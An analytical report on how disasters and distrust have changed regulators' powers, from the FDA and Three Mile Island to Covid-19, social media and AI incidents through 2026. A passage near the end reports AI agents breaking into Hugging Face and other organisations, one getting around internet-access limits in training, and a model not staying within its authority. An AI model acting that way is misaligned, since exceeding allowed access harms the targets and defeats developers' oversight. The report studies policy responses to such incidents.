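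Congress had been considering a replacement for the 1906 drug law since 1933, but the bill had stalled. The disaster led Congress to pass it in June 1938 and to strengthen it with a new section that required manufacturers to submit evidence of a drug's safety before selling it.

The FDA's funding took much longer to increase. FDA Consumer's *The Story Of The Laws Behind The Labels* (1981) reports that the agency still had roughly its 1938 budget and staff at the start of the 1950s. In 1955 a citizens' committee, adopting recommendations drafted by an industry lawyer, called for three to four times as much money. The budget then rose from $5 million in 1955 to more than $320 million in 1980, or about twentyfold after inflation. The staff grew from under 1,000 to over 7,000, partly because the agency took over other programmes. This supports the erosion view's claim that anger doesn't produce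 funding for enforcement. It doesn't show that distrust caused the shortage, since nobody seems to have withheld money from the FDA because they distrusted it.

Even with few staff, the FDA used its new power to prevent a much larger disaster. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in dozens of countries. Frances Kelsey, one of a handful of FDA medical officers, refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was inadequate, as FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts. The 1938 law let a company start selling a drug after 60 days if the agency did nothing, so Kelsey kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of babies.

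The company had already given thalidomide to about 1,200 American doctors for trials, which the law allowed. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* counts 17 affected births in the United States. Public fury over the drug helped Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating drug prices and marketing since 1959. According to *Orphans in the Market*, his original bill had too little support, and Congress passed a revised version after removing most of the measures to increase price competition. From October 1962, manufacturers had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it until the FDA actively approved it.

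The FDA had prevented most of the harm in the United States, so the public had little reason to distrust it. President Kennedy gave Kelsey an award, and the FDA's historian, John Swann, says that after 1962 people began to expect the government to protect them. Swann worked for the agency he was praising, but his account is plausible. The 1962 law shows that distrust of a company can strengthen a regulator that people think has done well, but it doesn't show what happens when people distrust the regulator itself.

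Some critics think the 1962 law was the wrong response. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls it "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and points out that tests on pregnant rats and mice would have missed the harm thalidomide did. But the law also required controlled trials in people. The economist Sam Peltzman made a more serious objection in 1973, when he calculated that companies introduced fewer than half as many new drugs a year after the law as before it. Some of the missing drugs probably would not have helped patients, because the FDA later judged about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 to be ineffective. The number of new drugs also fell in other countries. Still, patients may have died waiting for useful drugs, and those deaths are much harder to count than deaths from a poisonous medicine.

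### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve was closed and cut back the emergency water supply, so part of the reactor's core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the roughly two million people nearby received an average radiation dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

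The NRC received much of the blame. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which called for fundamental changes at the NRC, above all in its attitudes. Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* reports that the operators' training had met the NRC's standards, but that the Kemeny Commission found those standards shallow. The NRC hired a lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, to lead its own inquiry. According to Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004), his report described the agency as "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all".

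The NRC nevertheless gained power after the accident. It expanded a small programme of resident inspectors, who work full-time at a plant, to every operating plant, and had filled 94 percent of the planned posts by December 1980. It also set up an office to study data from operating plants. One reason for the office was that operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had dealt with a similar stuck valve in 1977, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island. Congress raised the maximum fine from $5,000 to $100,000 a day for each violation. The NRC acknowledges that public fear and distrust increased after the accident, so it gained these powers while losing standing.

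Distrust did weaken one of the new rules. From August 1980 the NRC would not license a new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan. This was a safety rule for companies, but it accidentally came to depend on public cooperation, because a plan normally needed the help of state and local governments. The Senate had narrowly rejected proposals to let the NRC make plans for states that refused. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that people could not safely leave the area in an emergency and declined to help plan for the Shoreham plant. The plant was finished at a cost of about $6 billion but never entered commercial service. In 1987 the NRC changed its rule to accept plans drawn up by the companies, and the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire opened in 1990 although neighbouring Massachusetts had refused to cooperate.

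The industry also began to police itself. Utilities realised that a serious accident at one plant could ruin them all, because the public and Congress would not distinguish between careful and careless companies. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million and plans for 200 professional staff. It inspected and rated plants, and its president showed a room of chief executives each company's rating by name.

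Drawing on more than 100 interviews, Rees judged this system a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* attributes part of INPO's effectiveness to its contact with workers, managers and senior executives. When the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, INPO pressed the company's board until the board replaced the senior management.

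In this case the spillover of distrust made companies safer by giving them a reason to worry about each other's mistakes. AI companies may feel the same pressure if people treat one company's failure as evidence about all AI systems. But most American utilities in 1980 were regional monopolies, so a company could help a badly run plant elsewhere without losing customers. AI companies compete directly, and may prefer not to help a rival avoid a public failure. INPO also keeps its ratings confidential, which helps companies to be frank but prevents the public from checking the ratings.

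INPO also depended on the threat of government regulation. Walker writes that utilities wanted to improve their management partly so that the NRC would interfere less. Without the NRC, INPO could have embarrassed executives but not closed Peach Bottom.

Plant safety seems to have improved, though not immediately. After the mid-1980s, reactors had fewer emergency shutdowns and failures of safety systems, and workers received less radiation. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) reports that the average number of significant events a year had been close to zero for more than 25 years. But the NRC has an interest in reporting good figures, and companies would probably have learned from experience even without an accident. It is also hard to infer the chance of a rare meltdown from minor events. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten most of the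 way through the reactor's steel lid, and neither INPO nor the NRC's resident inspectors had noticed it in time.

Some critics doubt that the NRC used its powers enough. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, by POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, quotes an NRC commissioner who in 1985 accused his colleagues of being openly hostile to their regulatory mission. The group argues that the NRC gave in to the industry throughout the 1980s. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, made nearly the opposite complaint, that the NRC required too many safety devices, some of which interacted in ways that created new dangers. Both criticisms could be right, since a regulator can insist on unnecessary equipment and still overlook bad management.

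American companies had cancelled 28 nuclear plants by early 1985, some of them nearly finished. The rules introduced after the accident raised costs, but demand for electricity was also falling, interest rates were high and some construction was very poor. The industry had been in trouble since the mid-1970s. If coal replaced many of the cancelled plants, the extra air pollution probably killed people, as it seems to have done after Germany's nuclear exit. The response therefore looks better if we count only reactor safety than if we count every death from producing electricity.

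### Covid-19 and public health powers

Public health officials in many American states lost powers after Covid-19 began. Kaiser Health News found in September 2021 that at least 26 states had passed laws permanently weakening those powers. At least 16 of those states had limited officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation. By March 2023, at least 30 states had such laws, according to the *Washington Post*, and nearly all of those states had Republican legislatures.

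During the Covid-19 pandemic, states mostly restricted public health officials. Platt and colleagues (2023) found 191 state laws on public health authority enacted between January 2021 and May 2022. Of these, 65 reduced emergency powers, 17 expanded them, and 163 regulated specific measures such as masks. Some laws did more than one of these.

The restrictions took several forms:

- Ohio's legislature gave itself the power to cancel health orders, and set a limit of 90 days on a state of emergency unless it agreed to an extension.
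- Pennsylvania's voters narrowly approved a constitutional amendment in May 2021 that ends a governor's disaster declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.
- North Dakota barred state officials from requiring people to wear masks.

Some of these limits apply to every kind of disaster. If an AI-driven cyberattack cut off electricity in Pennsylvania, the governor would need the legislature's agreement to extend the state of emergency beyond 21 days, because of a limit that arose from a dispute over Covid-19. The effect on public safety might be small, since a frightened legislature would probably agree quickly. But surveys of trust can't detect this kind of spillover, because a legal limit can outlast the distrust that produced it and can restrict officials whom nobody distrusted.

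It is hard to say how much distrust contributed to the laws. The pattern of Republican states passing them suggests that partisanship played a part, and some legislatures were restraining a governor from the other party. But partisanship can't be the full explanation, because legislators in Ohio, Indiana and North Dakota overrode vetoes by Republican governors. Campaigners had also prepared for the opportunity. In January 2021 the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes bills for state legislators, approved a model law to limit emergency powers.

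People did distrust health agencies. SteelFisher and colleagues (2023) asked 4,208 American adults in February 2022 why they did or didn't trust the agencies. Those with little trust mostly thought that politics had influenced the agencies' advice or that the advice had been inconsistent. Perlis and colleagues (2024) found in a series of large online surveys that the share of adults with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from about 72 percent in April 2020 to 40 percent in January 2024. Neither study tested whether distrust caused any state to change its laws.

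Many people objected to **the rules themselves**. A parent could think health officials were honest and competent but still oppose closing schools for a year. Someone else could accept the closures but think elected legislators should have approved them. These objections would lead to similar laws without any general distrust of public health. The three explanations are hard to separate because distrust, Republican voting and opposition to restrictions usually went together. Researchers could compare states with similar politics but different rules in 2020 to see whether stricter rules led to tighter limits on officials later.

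Funding for public health changed differently from public health powers. In late 2022 the federal government awarded about $3 billion to strengthen state and local health departments. In 2025, under the next administration, the health department led by the vaccine critic Robert F. Kennedy Jr. tried to withdraw about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants. It also ended 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that companies had developed fastest against Covid-19. These decisions fit the erosion view better than the state laws do, because they reduced the capacity to respond to a new disease, including one that someone might design with the help of AI. Distrust of vaccines helped make Kennedy a national political figure, but he got the post through an alliance with Donald Trump, and most voters did not base their vote on who would become health secretary.

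American states had moved in the opposite direction twenty years earlier. After someone posted letters containing anthrax in 2001, lawyers drafted a model law to give health officials stronger emergency powers, and most states adopted parts of it. Everyone could blame the attacker, and officials did not have to close businesses for months. This suggests that people are more likely to object to public health powers after officials have used the powers on them, and that fear of disease alone doesn't make people object.

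### Social media

Scandals involving mostly the same social media companies have led to very different laws in different countries. Russia used Facebook and Twitter to interfere in the 2016 American election. In 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. The same year, a United Nations investigator said that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, where the army had driven out hundreds of thousands of Rohingya. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research that linked Instagram to worse body image among some teenage girls.

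By the end of 2025 the United States still had no general federal law on social media safety or data privacy. Congress had passed narrower laws, such as a 2025 act that requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes. A broader bill to protect children passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House of Representatives never voted on it. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion, a record for a privacy case but less than a month of the company's revenue.

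Americans strongly distrusted social media companies, but their complaints conflicted. In a February 2024 Pew survey, 78 percent said these companies had too much power in politics, including large majorities of both parties. Democrats mostly wanted platforms to remove more false and hateful posts. Many Republicans thought platforms were already removing conservative opinions, and 93 percent of Republicans thought it likely that platforms censored political views on purpose. A law that satisfied one group would have angered the other. The companies also lobbied heavily, and constitutional free speech protections limit what Congress can require.

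The dispute damaged institutions that studied the problem. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a board to coordinate its work on disinformation, then suspended it after three weeks because critics called it a ministry of truth. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had tracked false claims about elections, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and a congressional committee's demands for documents. The same year, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers see which posts were spreading. In January 2025 Meta announced it would stop paying independent fact-checkers in the United States, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said they had been too politically biased.

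This strongly supports the claim that distrust can reduce institutional capacity. Many of the people who attacked Stanford's researchers believed they were helping the government censor conservatives. An organisation that tests AI models could face a similar accusation if one party came to see "safety" as political control of what a chatbot says. But the companies also had commercial reasons to end the work, since moderation costs money and offends users. Elon Musk, who wanted to cut Twitter's costs and loosen its rules, dismissed many of its moderators after he bought the company in 2022.

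Other countries passed laws that gave regulators new powers over the same companies. The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It also requires large platforms to give approved researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the act, fining X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

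Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, after years of campaigning by the parents of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in 2017 after viewing posts about self-harm. The Act allows the communications regulator, Ofcom, to fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue. It passed even though public trust in the government was low. An OECD survey in 2023 found that only 27 percent of people in Britain had high or moderately high trust in the national government, compared with an average of 39 percent across the countries surveyed.

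Australia acted faster after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 and broadcast the killings on Facebook. Within three weeks, Australia's parliament made it a crime for platforms to fail to remove such material quickly. In 2024 it voted to ban children under 16 from having accounts on major platforms. When the ban began in December 2025, companies removed about 4.7 million accounts. These removals do not yet show that Australian children are happier or safer.

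The European and British laws also show how long regulation can take. Ofcom began enforcing the main duties in Britain in 2025, eight years after Molly Russell's death. A similar delay would be much more dangerous for advanced AI, because regulators might still be consulting on how to test one generation of systems when companies released the next. But a country with a working regulator can extend the regulator's duties. Ofcom told companies in 2024 that the Online Safety Act covered some AI chatbots, though the act was not written mainly for them.

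Regret about social media has also become an argument for regulating AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act on social media and should not make the same mistake with AI. Congress passed no general AI safety law in the next two years.

### What people blamed the regulator for

The obvious hypothesis is that regulators gain power when people blame a company and lose it when people blame the regulator. Three Mile Island doesn't fit, because two official inquiries severely criticised the NRC and it still gained powers. The cases fit better if we distinguish between blaming a regulator for doing too little and blaming it for doing too much:

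| Failure | Main complaint about public authorities | Legal powers afterwards | Money and staff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | The law left the FDA too weak | Expanded within a year | Little growth until after 1955 |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Few, since the FDA had refused approval | Expanded | Already growing |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The NRC was lax and badly managed | Expanded | Inspectors at every operating plant |
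| Covid-19, from 2020 | Restrictions went too far or lasted too long | Reduced in at least 30 states | Temporary federal grants, then cuts |
| Social media in the US, from 2016 | Too little protection, or too much censorship | Few new powers | Disinformation research shrank |
| Social media in the EU, Britain and Australia | Too little protection | Expanded | Regulators hired staff for the new duties |

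People who think a regulator was careless usually want stricter regulation, even if they no longer respect the people in charge, while those who think it interfered too much want to restrain it. Social media in the United States produced both complaints, and Congress did little.

Two other American examples fit this pattern. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission considered banning some television advertising to children. Critics called the agency a national nanny, and in 1980 Congress restricted its powers and briefly let its funding lapse. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators found that the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing do too much of its own safety checking. Congress responded in 2020 by tightening the agency's control over that work. These examples are only a weak test, because one could choose others that fit less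 well.

If the pattern holds for AI, a regulator that failed to notice a dangerous model would probably gain powers, although its leaders' reputations would suffer. Those powers would come too late if the model had already done irreversible damage. A regulator that blocked a popular product over a danger that never appeared might be in more trouble, as might a government that required everyone to prove their identity before using a chatbot. The Robodebt and Dutch benefits scandals also involved governments that used their power too harshly, and they led to proposals to restrain governments' own use of algorithms. Such restraints don't prevent a government from regulating AI companies, unless people extend their distrust from one kind of government power to another.

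A simpler alternative is that failures strengthened regulators when Americans generally trusted the government and weakened them later. About three-quarters of Americans trusted the federal government to do what was right most of the time in 1958, four years before the thalidomide law, and only about a fifth did in 2024. A defender of the erosion view could say that the drug laws depended on trust that no longer exists. But only about a quarter trusted the government in 1980, when the NRC was hiring inspectors after Three Mile Island, and trust was very low when Congress tightened control of aircraft certification in 2020. Low trust may make a strong response less likely, but it doesn't rule one out.

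### Failures that led to nothing

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars of regulation commonly say new laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Even if they are right, most failures may not lead to new laws. Suppose an industry has 50 serious failures, 10 of which lead to new laws, and legislators pass two more laws without any failure. Someone who looks only at the laws will find a failure behind 10 of the 12, and may conclude that failures usually strengthen regulation, even though only one in five did.

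Several failures led to little or no reform. When Walter Campbell asked for a stronger drug law in 1937, he pointed out that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had already killed and blinded people and was still doing so. Those deaths and injuries had not led Congress to pass a stronger law. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 caused no disaster and led to no general reform, although it was a warning of the accident at Three Mile Island eighteen months later.

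More harm doesn't reliably produce a faster response. Thousands of children in West Germany were born with injuries from thalidomide, compared with 17 in the United States. Yet West Germany did not pass a law requiring companies to prove that new medicines were safe and effective until 1976, fourteen years after Congress did. It was largely luck that the United States had a bill ready from Senator Estes Kefauver and a national hero in Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had refused to approve thalidomide.

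The Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster led to a powerful regulator in the United States, but similar poisonings elsewhere have not always done so. Diethylene glycol, the poison in the elixir, has since killed children in several countries. In 2022 about 70 children died in the Gambia, and investigators suspected contaminated cough syrups from an Indian company. India responded by requiring government laboratories to test cough syrup before export. The rule did not cover medicine sold within India, and in 2025 more than 20 Indian children died after taking a syrup that contained the same poison.

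The choice of cases can also make failures seem to weaken regulators more often than they do. The restrictions on American health officials became famous because they were dramatic, while health departments that kept their powers attracted no attention. Social media scandals look like a failure of regulation mainly to someone who studies the United States. To estimate how often failures strengthen regulators, researchers would have to list comparable failures in many countries before they knew the outcomes. The four cases here can't provide that estimate, but they do show that a regulator can lose public trust and still gain legal powers, and that it can then wait almost twenty years for the money to use new powers.

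## What AI incidents in 2025 and 2026 led to

AI has now caused enough scandals that we can compare their dates with the dates of AI laws. A scandal can't have influenced a law signed before it happened. If legislators drafted a law before a scandal and passed it afterwards, some may have voted for it because of the scandal, but its main ideas came earlier.

### Chatbots and minors

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had also killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The next month, parents testified before a Senate subcommittee, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions.

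Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, three months after the first lawsuit, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, seven weeks after the second. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it would stop minors from using chatbots altogether.

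The companies also changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats that November. Washington and Oregon passed their own companion chatbot laws in 2026.

All this supports the demand view, but SB 243 has almost nothing to do with advanced AI. California's law on the most capable models is SB 53, which Newsom had signed two weeks earlier. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 grew out of a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 and a report he then commissioned from experts, rather than out of any single scandal. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

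A supporter of the demand view could argue that news about chatbots and teenagers made legislators more willing to vote for any AI bill, including SB 53. The timing is consistent with this, but nobody has measured it.

Anger about harm to children protected some state AI laws from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that his adviser David Sacks promised to leave laws on children's online safety alone. Sacks made no such promise about laws on the most capable models. A House subcommittee also advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children that month, some of them about chatbots. Many of the narrow bills had support from both parties, while broader ones exposed disagreements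 over enforcement and over whether federal law should override state law.

### Sexualised deepfakes

The European Union responded unusually quickly to sexualised deepfakes. In late December 2025 the social network X let its chatbot, Grok, edit pictures, and users produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and girls who had not consented. According to Seck and Maier's *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (2026), European authorities opened investigations almost immediately under existing laws on online platforms and personal data. Parliament and the member states then agreed to ban AI systems that make such images, a deal announced on 7 May in the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal.

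Legislators could move this fast because a suitable bill was already in progress. On 19 November 2025, before the scandal, the Commission had proposed to simplify the EU's AI Act and postpone parts of it. Legislators added the ban to that bill. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to decide who gets welfare benefits, will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI used as a safety component in products covered by other EU safety laws, the duties will apply from August 2028.

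The same law therefore banned one harmful use of AI that had outraged people and delayed protection against other harms that attract less attention. The European Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The other, Michael McNamara, emphasised the ban and said the Act's basic structure had survived.

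The Commission had proposed the delay before the scandal, so the scandal can't have caused it. But the scandal may have made the delay easier to vote for, since members could tell voters that they had banned nudifying apps. That would support the misdirection view, but the vote alone can't confirm it, because industry already wanted the delay and the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

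The ban targets a real harm fairly precisely. Providers may not sell a system that can make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has adequate safeguards against doing so. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and reports that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta on the ban's first day what they were doing about nudifying apps on their services.

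Enforcement started less well. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found nine of the ten most popular nudifying websites in the EU still accessible that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the national regulators that the AI Act requires, 15 months after the deadline, and 11 other countries had made temporary appointments. The websites may disappear once regulators begin issuing fines, but countries without a regulator cannot issue them.

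The ban doesn't address the dangers of advanced AI. It might still help a little, because the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, will take part in enforcing it and gain practice investigating AI companies.

Legislators may find a harm like this easier to act on because it happens to people like them. The Grok images included fakes of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. Iluobe and Selvan (2026) make a similar point in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* about Africa, where disinformation and deepfakes often affect politicians directly. They read 35 speeches and statements that African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, along with national AI strategies. When these documents discussed safety, they mostly covered present harms such as disinformation, biased algorithms and lost jobs, and included little about risks from increasingly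 capable systems. The study can't show that the present harms drew attention away from those risks, since governments with urgent shortages of doctors or electricity might have ignored the risks anyway.

### Intrusions by AI agents

In the intrusions of 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set, which resembles the feared behaviour of advanced AI much more closely than a harmful chatbot does. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and disclosed a fourth incident in September. Another intrusion involved the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance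 scheme, and a hearing in Sydney followed.

The companies responded first:

- OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.
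- OpenAI paused other training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during a training run.
- Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority.

These pauses are probably the most direct safety measures to come from any AI incident, since they stopped work on the systems concerned. But public distrust may have had little to do with them. A company whose agents attack someone else's computers has technical and legal reasons to stop, even if the public never learns of it. OpenAI also decided when to resume its August training, and another agent exceeded its limits less than a month later.

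The intrusions led OpenAI to ask for regulation too. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that the industry coordinate to slow development, and committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

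Two official inquiries became public in September. The Hugging Face attack prompted Senator Josh Hawley to open an inquiry into it. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed a wider inquiry into AI companies, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. That disclosure therefore can't have prompted the FTC inquiry, though it may have changed what investigators asked about.

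Several laws and bills that look like responses to the July intrusions were signed or introduced before anyone had disclosed them. Illinois's governor had already signed SB 315, a law on the safety of the most capable models, and California legislators had introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in February 2025. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and avoid conflicts of interest. Both ideas could help with advanced AI, and the intrusions may have won them support, but legislators proposed them for other reasons.

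The main federal bill also came first. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful actions without meaningful human oversight. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, and could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation.

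The draft therefore contained rules for something like the July intrusions a month before they happened. It was later split into separate bills, and the part on catastrophic risk was introduced as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act had not had a hearing by mid-September, and that none of the 11 bills that had cleared another committee had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Kingdon's model would predict quicker progress, because a proposal was ready when a dramatic problem occurred.

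*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a September draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the bipartisan talks had reached a standstill and that no committee would act before the November election. Ted Cruz, the Republican who was leading the talks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, said the parties had not agreed on the bill.

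### The White House accord

President Trump instead chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) links the concern that preceded the accord to the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported. The accord's text supports this link, because the companies promised to prevent their models from hacking or accessing other systems in unintended ways.

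Each company agreed to set up four layers of control. Its developers monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, particularly where it might help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

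As written, this is close to the audit regime that Brauner and Chan proposed, and it applies to the most capable models. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or standard way to test a model, so two companies could comply while checking quite different things. A company also faces no fine for ignoring the accord. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the accord says its measures could later become law, and the companies promised to adopt them whether or not that happens.

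The government has not set up a way to enforce the promise. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave the group a role in enforcing the accord, and noted that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the group will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. Clayton has said the group will also consider what Congress could do.

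The president had taken a slightly firmer approach in June, before the July intrusions. Crowell & Moring describe an order that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable models before release, apparently because officials worried about the models' hacking abilities. The firm thinks the White House "went in the other direction" in September by endorsing self-policing, even though public concern about AI had grown.

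### Which measures bind and which reach advanced AI

| Measure | Date | What came before it | Legally binding | Covers advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | An earlier bill and an expert report | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 243 | Signed October 2025 | Deaths of teenagers who used chatbots | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | No single scandal | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes |
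| Illinois SB 315 | Signed before the July intrusions became public | Not the July intrusions | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | A draft from June | Not passed | Yes |
| Senate draft | September 2026 | The intrusions | Not passed | Yes |
| White House accord | September 2026 | The intrusions | No | Yes |
| EU ban on nudifying systems | Applies from December 2026 | The Grok scandal | Yes | No |

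Some binding measures in this table followed a particular harm and others cover advanced AI, but none did both. Anger about children and sexual images led to laws on those subjects. The intrusions drew attention to the right companies and the right danger, which is what one would expect if concern carries over more easily when the current harm resembles the later one. But they had not yet led to a binding federal law by the start of December.

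The intrusions may need more time to lead to legislation, since they became public only in July and California took a year to go from the first chatbot lawsuit to SB 243. A grieving parent can also tell a legislator exactly what happened to her child, whereas the intrusions mostly harmed organisations, whose losses are hard to picture.

### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 voters gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, changing who will write the next laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts those majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

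Campaigners on both sides of the AI regulation debate claimed victories in the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First, which favours stricter rules, spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Leading the Future, which wants lighter federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Its higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI.

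The election is weaker evidence for the demand view than the exit poll suggests. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe Democrats who won in Texas and Ohio by campaigning on unease about data centres, but also mention that national conditions were strongly against Republicans. Democrats might have won many of these races anyway. The Cato Institute generally opposes regulation, but its *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) is right that AI came closest to being on the ballot in the local votes on data centres, and that those votes give Congress no guidance on testing models.

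A larger majority doesn't remove the main obstacles in Washington. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

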